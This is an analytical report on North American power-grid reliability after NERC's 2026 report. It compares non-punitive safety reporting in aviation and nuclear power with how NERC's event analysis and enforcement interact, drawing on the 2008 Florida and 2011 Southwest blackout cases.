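NERC released the 2026 edition on June 24. According to the American Public Power Association, the report found that the system remained reliable in 2025 but that new risks were reducing the margin for error. This finding applies to the continent as a whole but not to every part of it, since the Wyoming blackout happened that year.

Some results improved. Conventional power plants performed better in the hardest week of winter weather, which NERC attributed partly to owners' preparations for the cold. Batteries helped correct frequency quickly and smooth the output of wind and solar farms. A year earlier, in 2024, transmission outages were shorter and less severe, according to NERC's *Grid Reliable and Resilient in 2024; However, Emerging Risks Create New Challenges*.

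Over the whole of 2025, however, conventional plants were less dependable. Utility Dive reported that their forced outage rate rose to 9.2%, while in the past it had rarely exceeded 8%. Roughly, this rate is the time plants spend broken down divided by the time they spend either running or broken down. NERC counts partial breakdowns in proportion and gives large plants more weight. The rate can rise merely because plants run less. A plant that is broken down for 200 hours has a rate of 10% if it runs for 1,800 hours, but 5% if it runs for 3,800 hours.

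That cannot fully explain 2025, because the energy that plants were unable to supply also rose, by 39.8 million megawatt-hours at coal plants and 19.1 million at combined-cycle plants, which burn gas and use the waste heat to make more electricity. Together, these increases are equivalent to another 6,700 megawatts being out of service all year. No single event caused the increase, which was spread over much of the year, according to *Reliable Is Not the Same as Resilient*, a commentary by Qualitrol, a company that sells grid monitoring equipment.

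NERC attributes the outages to age and changing use. Most large coal units are over 40 years old, and many coal and combined-cycle plants now have to start and stop regularly, which they were not built to do. NERC surveyed owners of units whose outages had risen substantially and received 26 responses. In 16 cases, equipment damage had significantly prolonged an outage, and in eight the owner had trouble getting parts or other supplies. NERC concluded that the answers "align with, but do not prove" the industry's account. The survey could hardly prove it, because it covered only units chosen for their increased outages. NERC would also need to look at plants that started and stopped just as often without breaking down.

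Critics of climate policy have a different explanation. Montalbano, in *NERC 2026 State of Reliability Bears Warnings for Colorado*, an article for an advocacy group, notes that the forced outage rate of coal plants rose from 11.2% to 14.1% in a year, and argues that owners neglect plants that state law will soon make them close. A Colorado regulator lent this some support, saying the state had tried not to "overinvest" in maintaining plants near retirement. But the article attributes the long record of outages at its main example, a coal unit called Comanche 3, to construction defects as well as poor maintenance. NERC found that outages for regulatory reasons had increased more consistently than any others since 2017, but could not link them to any particular policy objective.

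NERC recommended specific, measurable indicators of generator performance, more trained maintenance staff, and continued publication of incident analyses and lessons. It also wants to monitor batteries more closely, after overheating during a routine test destroyed a 300-megawatt battery plant in January 2025.

### Why quiet years prove little

None of these indicators measures the chance of another blackout like the one in 2003. There have been too few such blackouts to estimate that chance by counting them.

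If large blackouts occur independently at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of ten years without one is e^(−10*r*), which falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.3. So after ten years without a large blackout, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3 a year, or roughly one every three years. In general, the upper limit is about three divided by the number of years without a large blackout. North America has not had a cascade as large as that of August 2003 in the 23 years since, so the upper limit for one that size is about 0.13 a year, or one every eight years.

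Showing that reforms have worked is even harder. If such blackouts used to happen once every 25 years on average, NERC would need 75 years without one to be equally confident that the rate had fallen. Older data does not help much, because the grid of the 1960s had no solar farms or data centres and few computers.

NERC also cannot assume that the chance of a cascade falls when everyday performance improves. PacifiCorp raises its automatic scheme's setting before switching, which improves the average by avoiding needless disconnections, but in Wyoming this removed a protection the grid needed. Data centres that switch to backup power likewise reduce their own interruptions but harm the grid. Computer simulations by Benjamin Carreras, Vickie Lynch, David Newman and Ian Dobson in 2003 showed that the effect can be general. In the simulations, some measures that prevented small blackouts made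 large ones more frequent. Their model was much simpler than a real grid, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

### Counting near misses instead

NERC therefore also relies on leading indicators, which are meant to change before customers are harmed. Exceeded limits, misoperations and weak frequency response are common enough to show a trend within a few years. The risk of a cascade depends on both how often these events happen and how likely each one is to spread, but NERC's counts cover only how often they happen. If misoperations fell by a fifth while more heavily loaded lines doubled the chance of each one spreading, the risk of a cascade from misoperations would rise by 60% even as the indicator improved.

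Such counts can prompt action before a blackout, as they did with sudden losses of data-centre demand. After the 1,500-megawatt loss in Virginia in 2024, there were two losses of about 1,800 and 1,300 megawatts in 2025, and many of more than 100 megawatts. NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) lists numerous such losses since 2022 among the board's reasons for approving the Level 3 alert. Instruments also register a sudden drop of 1,000 megawatts whether or not any company reports it. But the series gave little idea of how large the next loss would be. The 3,800-megawatt loss in Dominion's territory came four weeks after the 2026 edition and was the largest in PJM's history. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements after 3.8 GW of load* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM is now considering rules to make data centres stay connected.

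Energy emergencies have revealed risks that the seasonal forecasts missed. NERC lists two episodes in 2024 that reached the most serious level, one during the January cold and one in Alberta in July. Both were in areas that NERC had rated as normal risk for the season. Emergencies can also reveal risks when other indicators look good. Robb (2026) told Congress that many operating measures looked strong even though close calls like Fern were prevalent.

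The measures failed most clearly in Wyoming. A count of exceeded limits depends on operators having correct limits and tools that detect when those limits are exceeded. PacifiCorp's program showed no violations on the morning of the blackout, so NERC had nothing to count. WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026) marks several indicators red for the last quarter of 2025, but it attributes this to a significant outage, evidently the Wyoming one, so the indicators only recorded the blackout after it happened.

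NERC could estimate the missing quantity by simulating what would have followed each near miss if one more thing had gone wrong. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long done something similar for reactors, estimating how likely it was that an incident would have led to core damage. For the grid, the accuracy of the estimates would depend on models of how equipment behaves in a disturbance, and planners' models did not predict the data-centre losses. In its Level 3 alert, NERC asks line owners to install recorders, which would supply some of the measurements needed to correct the models.

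## The case for shielding reports from penalties, and the case against

NERC's record of near misses depends on companies reporting things that nobody else may have noticed, but such a report can be evidence that the company broke a rule. Non-punitive reporting tries to remove this deterrent by fully or partly shielding reporters from penalties based on what they disclose. US aviation has offered some version of it since 1968.

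### Four kinds of protection

Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction, descends too early and then reports the mistake. "Non-punitive" could mean any of four things:

- **Immunity:** the regulator does not penalise the pilot for the early descent, even if it has other proof.
- **A limit on evidence:** nobody may use the report against the pilot, but the regulator can still act on proof from elsewhere, such as a radar recording.
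- **Confidentiality:** whoever receives the report does not reveal who sent it or, in some systems, what it contains.
- **A separate receiver:** the report goes to a body that has no power to penalise the pilot.

A system can offer one of these without the others. Denmark's aviation regulator, for example, receives reports itself, but it may not prosecute people based on them and cannot legally disclose them.

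### NASA's reporting system for aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and barely missed the mountain. That airline quickly warned its own pilots, but nobody told the other airlines, according to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*.

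The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme the following spring and promised pilots and controllers immunity from disciplinary action if they reported promptly. *FAA History Lesson* (2008) quotes the exceptions, which included "reckless operations", gross negligence, crimes and accidents. The FAA soon decided that people would report more freely to someone else, and in August 1975 the space agency NASA agreed to run what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

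FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes a system in which anyone involved in aviation can send NASA a report. NASA's staff first refer any reports of crimes or accidents to the authorities, with the names attached. For every other report, they stamp the strip bearing the reporter's name, return it as a receipt without keeping a copy, and delete anything that could identify the people involved. The FAA may not use these reports in enforcement. As of 2021, there had been no breach of confidentiality under NASA.

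The FAA may still hear of the same mistake from another source. It can then record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
3. The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
4. The pilot reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she knew or should have known about it.

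A finding counts against the pilot even when the FAA waives the penalty, so a pilot can in effect use the waiver only once every five years.

The number of reports grew from about 3,000 to 32,000 a year, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*. Part of that growth probably comes from pilots protecting themselves from penalties, since a pilot who fears that the FAA saw a mistake has the most to gain from filing. The number of reports also overstates how much people learn from the system, because less than 20% of them enter its database, according to FAA's *Business Rules*.

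### Airlines, accident investigators and nuclear operators

Many airlines run their own programmes, in which employees report to the company. FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) describes the aim as finding the precursors of accidents. A committee, usually with members from the airline, the FAA and the employees' union, decides whether to accept each report and what the employee should do to correct the problem. According to SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP)*, employees who complete the correction generally avoid a penalty, but those who don't lose their protection. Because the committee knows who sent the report, it can ask questions and arrange retraining, which NASA's system cannot do once the name has been removed. But employees have to trust a committee that includes their regulator.

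These programmes have exceptions too. FAA's *Guidelines for Excluding ASAP Reports* rules out reports that appear to involve crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification, although the committee can reconsider them if an investigation clears the employee. SKYbrary adds reckless conduct and intentional violations. Since 2018, federal law has presumed that an employee's report qualifies, and FAA's *Acceptance of Voluntarily Provided Safety Information* reproduces that law.

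The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, has a narrower protection, aimed at lawsuits. The U.S. Code's *Title 49* bars the use of any part of the board's report on an accident in a suit for damages. But the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* confirms that the investigators' factual reports are admissible. A lawyer can therefore show a jury that a bolt had cracked, but not that the board thought the crack caused the crash. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in which the judge struck out both the board's report and the parts of an expert's statement that drew on it.

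The FAA can still act on what the board finds, despite the bar. The board does not rely on people to volunteer evidence, since anyone who knowingly hides part of a wrecked aircraft faces up to ten years in prison. The board also hears pilots' appeals against FAA penalties, so it has some part in enforcement.

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams to inspect and grade each plant roughly every two years. The public does not see the grades, but company heads learn how their rivals did, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums. INPO cannot fine anyone, and its work gives operators no immunity from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which does its own inspections. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the commission withhold INPO's reports on plant events from the public because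 INPO had supplied them voluntarily.

The political scientist Joseph Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that peer pressure works in this industry because a serious accident at one plant would threaten all the others. But in his account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, private criticism had its greatest effect after the public regulator had acted. INPO criticised the plant privately for years with little effect. The commission shut it down in March 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left.

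| System | Immunity | Limit on evidence | Confidentiality | Separate receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's reporting system | No fine or suspension for some inadvertent violations | Yes, except for crimes and accidents | Yes, except for crimes and accidents | NASA |
| Airlines' programmes | Correction usually replaces a penalty | For accepted reports | Partial, as the committee knows the reporter | None, as the FAA sits on the committee |
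| NTSB investigations | None | Only for the board's own reports, and only in damages suits | Little, as the board publishes its findings | The NTSB, for accidents |
| INPO inspections | None | No special rule | Grades stay within the industry | INPO, which the operators fund |

### Three premises behind the case for shielding

Supporters of these protections argue that operators know things the regulator does not, and that they disclose less when they expect disclosure to increase their penalties. In their view, the resulting loss of learning does more harm than the loss of deterrence.

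Operators clearly know more about near misses than regulators do. In 1966 Bobbie Allen, who headed the US government's air safety bureau, complained that nobody was learning from close calls that left "a live crew and an intact aircraft to tell the story". *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation on Denmark's reporting system, quotes the remark. Instruments have since narrowed the gap, but they rarely record why someone made a decision.

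The claim that penalties discourage reporting has been disputed. In 1971 Norman Tebbit, a British member of parliament, proposed a trial period in which people who reported near collisions would not be disciplined. According to Hansard (1971), the minister replied that there was "no evidence" that the possibility of discipline deterred pilots from reporting. Tebbit said air traffic controllers had told him that it did.

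Later evidence that prosecution discourages reporting came from the Netherlands. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet had to abandon its take-off at Amsterdam because a Boeing 747 was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors charged three controllers, and a court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. The journalist Julian Moxon reported that controllers then filed half as many incident reports, and the head of the Dutch air traffic control agency said it was still suffering the effects. In Italy, a controller and three administrators received long prison sentences over a runway collision in Milan in 2001. FlightGlobal warned of a similar reaction there, saying the sentences would teach staff to "keep your head down".

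In Denmark, publicity alone seems to have been enough to discourage reporting. A freedom-of-information request forced the aviation regulator to reveal the contents of reports in 1997, and by 1998 the regulator was receiving half as many reports as in 1996. Parliament unanimously changed the law in 2001. Over the next two years, reports about flight operations rose by more than 75%, according to ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System* (2003), a paper Denmark presented to the UN's aviation agency.

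The fall in Danish reporting is better evidence than the rise. The new law simultaneously made reporting compulsory, made reports confidential and protected reporters, so any of the three changes could account for the increase. None of these cases had a comparison group. Still, reporting fell sharply after exposure in two countries, and the Dutch controllers reacted to a prosecution that ended without punishment, so the minister's 1971 position would be difficult to defend now.

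The third premise, that learning is worth more than deterrence, has the least evidence. *Motivations for Incident Reporting*, a textbook chapter, warns that many reports only remind operators of hazards they already understand but cannot easily avoid, and that the money might do more good elsewhere. Denmark's experience is more encouraging. After reports showed that planes and vehicles were straying onto runways, the regulator ran a campaign about it in late 2002. Recorded cases in private aviation fell from 52 in 2003 to 9 in 2006. The fall may reflect pilots becoming less willing to report such cases, but reports of all kinds averaged about 3,700 a year.

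The case for shielding reports from penalties is much stronger for honest mistakes than for decisions to save money. A pilot already has a strong reason to listen carefully to instructions, because mishearing one could be fatal, so the threat of a fine adds little. But a power company saves money by putting off freeze protection, and shielding it from penalties would make delay even more attractive.

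### When does it pay a company to report?

A simple model shows how penalties affect the decision. Suppose a company discovers that it has broken a rule. If it reports the violation, it gains a benefit *b*, such as help in fixing the problem, but faces a chance *q* of a penalty *F*. If it stays silent, there is a chance *d* that the regulator finds out anyway and imposes a penalty *G*, which is larger because the company concealed the violation. Reporting is worth *b* − *qF* on average, and silence is worth −*dG*. So the company reports if

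*b* + *dG* > *qF*

If *b* is $20,000, *d* is 0.1, *G* is $1 million, *q* is 0.4 and *F* is $500,000, the left side is $120,000 and the right side is $200,000, so the company stays silent. The regulator can get the company to report by halving *q* or doubling *d*, but the two changes affect deterrence differently. The last column of the table shows the average cost of the violation to the company, minus any benefit from reporting.

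| Policy | *b* + *dG* | *qF* | Decision | Average cost of the violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $120,000 | $200,000 | Stay silent | $100,000 |
| Halve *q* to 0.2 | $120,000 | $100,000 | Report | $80,000 |
| Double *d* to 0.2 | $220,000 | $200,000 | Report | $180,000 |
| Reduce *q* to just under 0.24 | $120,000 | Just under $120,000 | Report | Just under $100,000 |
| Full immunity (*q* = 0) | $120,000 | $0 | Report | A gain of $20,000 |

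Better detection leads the company to report and raises the expected penalty for breaking the rule, but inspections cost money. Reducing *q* to just under 0.24 also leads the company to report, and it barely weakens deterrence, because a company that could keep quiet would pay no more than $100,000 on average anyway. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proved in 1994 that, more generally, a regulator can get reports without weakening deterrence by charging companies that confess slightly less than they could expect to pay by staying silent. Full immunity reduces the penalty more than is needed to get the reports.

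Near misses are different because outsiders seldom discover them. If *d* is only 0.01, the left side falls to $30,000, and the company will report only if *q* is below 0.06. The regulator then has to offer near immunity, but it gives up little because the company's expected loss from discovery was only $10,000.

In practice, a regulator does not know these numbers and has to set one policy for companies that differ. The company's own estimate of *q* also matters, and one well-publicised prosecution can raise that estimate for every company. *F* includes lawsuits and bad publicity, which the regulator's promise of leniency does not cover. The four protections are therefore not interchangeable. Immunity and limits on evidence reduce *q*, confidentiality reduces the part of *F* that comes from publicity, and a separate receiver makes it easier to believe that *q* is low.

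### Secrecy and regulators who get too close

Confidentiality protects the regulator as well as the reporter. In 1981 the US government fired three-quarters of its air traffic controllers for striking. The FAA then repeatedly cited a fall in reports of near collisions as a sign that flying was at least as safe as before. A consumer group doubted this and used the Freedom of Information Act to get the original reports from three of the FAA's nine regions. It found that many had never reached the FAA's database. Near collisions had in fact been rising since the strike. Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, told Congress that the FAA had to raise its count from 286 to 475 for 1983 and from 299 to 589 for 1984.

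Moore adds that safety specialists consider such counts a poor measure of risk, because whether an incident is a near collision depends on the pilot's judgement. The corrected figures therefore do not prove that flying had become more dangerous, but they show that the FAA had been reassuring the public with wrong numbers. Outsiders could discover this only by reading the original reports.

On October 28, 2026, the FAA finalised an order restricting public access to information that companies and other groups share voluntarily through the U.S. Aviation Safety Team, a partnership of government and industry. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* that this information will generally be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, possibly forever. The order excludes reckless conduct and possible crimes. The FAA may still publish anonymised findings and totals, though in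 the 1980s the totals were wrong.

The FAA's power to withhold information has some checks. The FAA must issue an order explaining why it should withhold the information, as Federal Register (2025) noted when the FAA proposed this one. It must find, among other things, that disclosure would discourage people from volunteering such information (Code of Federal Regulations, *What does it mean for the FAA to designate information as protected*). It must also release protected information if withholding it would conflict with its safety duties (Code of Federal Regulations, *Will the FAA ever disclose information that is designated as protected*). But the FAA makes these judgements itself. An outside auditor who could read the original reports and publish a verdict on the totals, without naming any pilots, would be a stronger check.

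A related danger is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. In 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had flown 46 airliners without required inspections for fuselage cracks. An FAA supervisor accepted this as a voluntary disclosure, which normally spared an airline a fine, and let the planes keep carrying passengers for several days before they were inspected. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress. The FAA proposed a penalty of $10.2 million in 2008, only after the case had attracted attention in Washington. The disclosure programme's rules did not allow the airline to keep flying the planes, but a supervisor who valued good relations with the airline could use the programme as a pretext for letting it do so.

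Having a separate body receive reports helps only if that body is independent of both the regulator and the industry. NASA does not depend on airlines for its budget. The companies that INPO grades also fund it, although each has a reason to want the others inspected strictly.

### Just culture and the problem of drawing the line

Supporters of shielding answer the charge that it protects negligence by appealing to just culture, in which an organisation does not punish honest mistakes but does punish recklessness and deliberate harm. European Union law has defined the term along these lines since 2014, excluding gross negligence and wilful violations from protection. NASA's system and the airlines' programmes make similar exceptions.

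Staff may not believe in a policy that shields reports from penalties. Paylor (2007) contrasted Britain's non-punitive reporting by air traffic controllers with a dispute in the United States, where a senior FAA official said the agency had a very strong safety culture and a controllers' union representative said it practised "a blame and punishment culture". In Europe, Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic, found that safety management had improved in every respect except reporting and data sharing. According to FlightGlobal, Eurocontrol blamed the lack of just-culture protection in most countries' laws and institutions.

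Honest mistakes are also hard to identify. In 1982 a US appeals court considered the case of an airline captain who had landed at the wrong town in Wyoming. It reasoned that a pilot who flies at the wrong height after misreading an instrument acts inadvertently, but one who chooses not to check the instrument does not. The second pilot may not have meant to fly at the wrong height either. Shackelford, a law firm, describes a later case in which the NTSB ruled that a pilot's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent, so the pilot could not have the waiver. In the FAA's surveys for 2005 to 2007, members of airline committees also reported difficulty interpreting "intentional disregard for safety", which was then one of the grounds for rejecting a report.

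Sidney Dekker argues in *Just Culture* (2007) that no definition can settle such cases, and that it matters more who decides them. A prosecutor who knows how an event ended may see recklessness where a colleague of the pilot would see a normal day's work. The airlines' committees partly address this by including people who know the job. But a committee of insiders may excuse a bad habit because everyone shares it. Christensen calls the slow spread of such habits "practical drift".

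Companies are harder to judge than pilots, because a company's decisions are spread over many people and years. Before the Wyoming blackout, staff had been working around a faulty simulation program that had not been fully repaired. That could happen without any individual being reckless, yet an organisation that knows about a fault and doesn't fix it has in some sense chosen the risk. If a regulator penalised companies only for faults they knew about, however, they would have a reason not to look for faults, or not to write down the ones they found. The FAA's waiver avoids part of this problem because its 10 days can start when a pilot should have known of the violation, so a pilot cannot extend the deadline by not looking.

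## How NERC's event reports and enforcement meet in practice

A power company that explains a disturbance to NERC gets much less protection than a pilot who reports a mistake to NASA. NERC promises it no immunity, and the regional entity that receives its report also enforces the standards. NERC does offer confidentiality, which keeps a report from the public and other companies but not from the government.

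### What the rules protect

In version 4.0 of its event analysis process, NERC promises to treat information as confidential if the company supplying it marks it confidential, or if it is critical energy infrastructure information, a legal category for details that could help someone attack the grid. But a US company that takes part acknowledges that its reports may go to government authorities, including FERC, on request.

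Staying out of the process would not keep the facts from FERC either, because the company would still have to file the mandatory reports and hand over data on request. For example, it would have to produce the relay logs that show when a breaker opened, but would not have to disclose that crews had been skipping a test for years unless investigators asked.

Reviews of large events are more formal. According to Texas RE's training presentation *Reliability 201*, NERC and FERC lead the review team for events in categories 3 to 5, order companies to preserve data, and send them formal requests for information.

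A few documents have stronger protection. WECC keeps its cause-code reports out of enforcement, but it doesn't do the same for the companies' own brief reports. Companies send cyber incident reports to NERC's security information-sharing centre, as ReliabilityFirst explains, and a firewall separates that centre from enforcement.

### FERC's one-way rule

The main guidance on how event analysis and enforcement should fit together dates from FERC's review of NERC in September 2010. Companies had complained about compliance investigations, in which staff look for violations of the standards. They said these investigations delayed event analyses and made people reluctant to provide information. NERC proposed to clarify the relationship so that information would keep flowing. FERC supported the proposal, but its guidance tied the two activities closely together:

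- A compliance investigation and an event analysis should run at the same time, because data may be lost if nobody secures it quickly.
- The event analysis team should send everything it collects to compliance staff at NERC and the regional entity as it comes in. FERC's staff can ask for it too.
- Information should generally flow only from the event analysis team to the compliance investigators, and not back.
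- Anyone who finds signs of a possible violation should pass them on, even during an inquiry too small to count as an event analysis.

FERC reasoned that sharing the material saves companies from answering the same questions twice. Compliance staff receive it after every event, so the analysts cannot tell from this whether an investigation is under way. The one-way rule exists because event analysis teams include industry volunteers, who might disclose confidential details of an investigation into another company.

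FERC's rule keeps investigations secret but leaves companies' reports open to the investigators. In aviation, the barrier works in the opposite direction, with NASA removing names from reports so that the FAA cannot use them against pilots.

FERC set one limit that helps companies. Investigators may not use the results of an event analysis in place of their own investigation, or to prejudge whether a company broke a standard. They can still start from what the company told the analysts.

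FERC applied the same guidance to major blackouts and small events, but its position is easier to defend for major blackouts. If a company's report revealed that it had ignored a standard and millions of people had lost power as a result, a regulator could hardly justify disregarding that evidence. After a small event, there is less harm to punish, and the company's account may be the only way to learn anything.

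### Asking companies to look for their own violations

NERC was then writing its first continent-wide event analysis process. Its technical committees had set up a working group in June 2010, whose tasks included defining a process to separate compliance issues from event analysis. The group began testing a first draft with the industry in October 2010 and a second in May 2011.

The second draft, reproduced in NERC's *Member Representatives Committee Agenda* (2011), linked event reports more closely to enforcement by adding a compliance self-assessment. A company would list every standard that the event might involve, explain in writing how it had complied, and report any possible violations. NERC promised "significant credit" in any enforcement case to companies that cooperated fully and on time.

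Suppose a company lost 350 megawatts of firm load for 40 minutes, a category 2 event. Under the draft, it would have had 20 business days to tell its regional entity which standards it was reviewing, and 60 business days from its brief report to submit the finished assessment. While its engineers explained the failure, their colleagues, probably with lawyers, would have been working out whether the explanation amounted to admitting a violation.

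The manual that went to NERC's board for approval in February 2012 condensed all this into a few sentences, and NERC's *Board of Trustees Agenda* (2012) includes the text.

| Version | Self-assessment | Deadlines | Promise of credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft of May 2011 | Encouraged for category 1, expected for categories 2 to 5 | 60 to 150 business days after the brief report, depending on category | "Significant credit" for full and timely cooperation |
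| Manual of December 2011, sent to the board in February 2012 | Expected, in proportion to the event's significance | None | None; refers companies to the enforcement programme's own documents |
| Version 4.0, in force from January 2020 | Not mentioned | None | None |

NERC also changed the programme's stated goals. In the 2011 draft, it wanted a culture that "promotes and rewards" self-critical review. It left "and rewards" out of the manual, although its website still mentions rewards.

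Dropping the self-assessment probably made the process less intimidating, since an engineer can now write a brief report without a parallel search for violations. But compliance staff can still see the report, and the process no longer includes a written promise that candour will count in a company's favour. NERC's penalty guidelines still list self-reporting and cooperation among the reasons for reducing a penalty.

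In February 2011 Gerry Cauley, then NERC's chief executive, told industry representatives that NERC's actions "may be driving compliance risk management more than reliability risk management", according to the minutes. In other words, companies might be working harder to avoid violations than to avoid blackouts. Cauley was talking about new standards, not event reports. He suggested a trial period in which auditors would give companies feedback on a new standard, so that the companies could learn it in "a test environment rather than in an enforcement environment".

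An alert from the previous autumn had raised a similar problem. NERC had asked owners to check whether their power lines had as much clearance from the ground and other objects as the lines' official ratings assumed, and to report what they found twice a year. It estimated from the data it had seen that there were thousands of discrepancies. A discrepancy could be a hazard of the kind that contributed to the 2003 blackout, but it could also be evidence that the owner had violated the standard on ratings. NERC followed the alert with a notice about compliance in January 2011.

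### How an event can lead to enforcement

An event can lead to enforcement most directly through a compliance investigation, which NERC, a regional entity or FERC can open. Events also affect enforcement more gradually, by influencing what auditors examine.

Each year NERC and the regional entities publish a plan for their Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program (CMEP), listing the risks that auditors should prioritise. NERC's *2025 ERO Enterprise Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program Implementation Plan* (2024) lists eight, chosen partly through event analysis, including extreme weather, inverter-based plants and inaccurate equipment ratings. Enforcement staff may also consider these risks when they set penalties. According to Texas RE's *2026 CMEP IP*, the following year's plan again used event analysis and added a risk covering new technologies and large customers such as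 data centres. Texas RE's *2026 CMEP IP Update* reports a further addition during the year, on the instructions that grid operators give one another.

These plans should do little to discourage reporting. If ten companies report trouble with inverters, auditors may look more closely at inverters everywhere, so a company that reported nothing would face the same scrutiny as those ten.

The effect on an individual company could be stronger. Regional entities adjust how often and how thoroughly they monitor each company according to the risk it poses, as NERC's *Risk-Based Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program (CMEP)* explains. Texas RE considers a company's performance as well as its inherent risk, which depends on things like its size and place in the grid. Auditors can treat a company's history of events as part of its performance. A company that reports many small events could then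 look worse than one that reports none, even if both had the same number. Auditors can avoid this mistake by treating frequent reports of small problems as a sign of good management, but a company has no guarantee that they will.

### Florida, 2008

On February 26, 2008, a short circuit occurred at a substation near Miami. Protective equipment should have isolated it almost at once, and there was a local backup. But a Florida Power & Light engineer had manually disabled both, according to a company filing for investors summarised in Troutman Energy Report's *FPL Hopes to Settle Investigation into 2008 Blackout with FERC* (2009).

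The fault therefore lasted long enough to disturb the grid across southern Florida. *NERC Case Notes*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, lists the losses as 22 transmission lines, 4,300 megawatts of generation and 3,560 megawatts of load. Millions of people lost power for several hours. Under the version 4.0 thresholds, this would be a category 3 event.

FERC, NERC and the regional entity for Florida formally investigated in private. In October 2009 FERC approved a settlement of $25 million, then the largest penalty for reliability violations. The company paid $10 million to the US Treasury and $10 million to NERC, and agreed to spend the other $5 million on measures that went beyond the standards, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FPL Accepts Largest Penalty Ever for Reliability Rules Violations* (2009). NERC's rules require it to use penalty money to reduce what it charges electricity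 users, so it does not profit from a large fine. But NERC signed the settlement, as FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2009) records, and it is also the body that asks companies to be open about their mistakes.

Nobody outside the company could have told from the blackout alone that an engineer had disabled the protection. The company disclosed this even though it was facing a large penalty. That is weak evidence that penalties do not always stop companies from disclosing mistakes, because investigators examining the substation would soon have found out anyway. The company's account also focused on one engineer, whose mistake was easier to admit than procedures that allowed one person to remove both layers of protection. If penalties distort companies' explanations, they probably do so by leading companies to admit the mistakes investigators will find anyway and say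 less about the management behind them.

### The Southwest, 2011

On September 8, 2011, a fault disconnected a 500-kilovolt line belonging to Arizona Public Service after a technician missed steps in a switching procedure at one end. The line was part of a major corridor that carries power from Arizona to southern California through the territory of the Imperial Irrigation District, a public utility (FERC, 2014). The line's power moved to other lines and transformers, which overloaded and disconnected in turn. The disturbance lasted 11 minutes and blacked out all of San Diego. About 2.7 million customers lost power in Arizona, California and Mexico, some for up to 12 hours. NERC's *September 2011 Southwest Blackout Event* reports that sewage pumps also stopped and the resulting spills closed beaches.

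FERC and NERC published a joint report on the causes on May 1, 2012, less than eight months later. Settlements followed in 2014 and 2015.

| Organisation | Role in 2011 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona Public Service | Owned the line that failed first | $3.25 million |
| Imperial Irrigation District | Ran the system that much of the power moved to | $12 million |
| California Independent System Operator | Ran most of California's grid | $6 million |
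| Southern California Edison | Neighbouring utility | $650,000 |
| Western Area Power Administration | Federal agency with transmission lines in the area | None, but agreed to make improvements |
| WECC, with its successor Peak Reliability | Coordinated the western grid | $16 million |

Most of this money went into the grid rather than to the government. The first four organisations agreed to more than $21 million in penalties but paid only a little over $7 million in cash, according to FERC (2015), and received credit for spending on the grid for the rest. Under FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2014), the Imperial Irrigation District paid $3 million of its $12 million penalty to the Treasury and NERC. WECC and Peak agreed to put $13 million into improvements. Such settlements can therefore pay for some of the remedies that event analysts recommend.

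FERC and NERC based the penalties on more than the technician's slip. They found that Arizona Public Service had failed to study the conditions expected that day and had not coordinated its studies with its neighbours, the National Law Review reported. The company neither admitted nor denied this. The federal agency agreed to add critical parts of neighbouring systems to its models, according to Utility Dive. Enforcement here identified organisational causes that a company reviewing its own conduct might have missed or played down, which is an argument for involving investigators in large events.

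WECC's penalty involved a different difficulty, because WECC was both the regional entity that enforced standards in the West and the coordinator responsible for watching the whole western grid. It could not credibly have investigated a blackout in which its own performance was at issue, so FERC and NERC had to. WECC moved the coordinating work into a separate company, Peak, in 2014.

The joint report also shows that lessons can come before penalties, since it was published about two years before the first settlement. But any company that takes part in a similar inquiry now knows that settlements may follow.

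### Softer treatment of minor violations

Cases like these are rare. Most violations are minor, such as a late equipment test or an incomplete record, and NERC now closes most of them without a penalty.

NERC began simplifying how it handled lower-risk violations because it could not keep up with them. In November 2011 John Norris, a FERC commissioner, told NERC's board that the backlog of violations was unsustainable and a distraction. NERC had just proposed a procedure called "find, fix, track and report", in which a lower-risk violation that a company had corrected would go into a short report instead of a full penalty case. FERC accepted the procedure in 2012 and approved two further measures in 2015. The compliance exception closes a minimal-risk violation outside the formal enforcement process, and self-logging lets a company with good internal controls keep a list of such violations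 instead of reporting each one separately.

Suppose a technician at such a company tests a relay two weeks late:

1. The company records the late test in its log, with the reason it posed little risk and what it is doing to prevent a repeat.
2. It sends the log to its regional entity every few months.
3. The regional entity checks the company's assessment of the risk and its remedy.
4. If the regional entity agrees, it treats the late test as a compliance exception, with no penalty.
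5. NERC passes the record to FERC, which can still review it.

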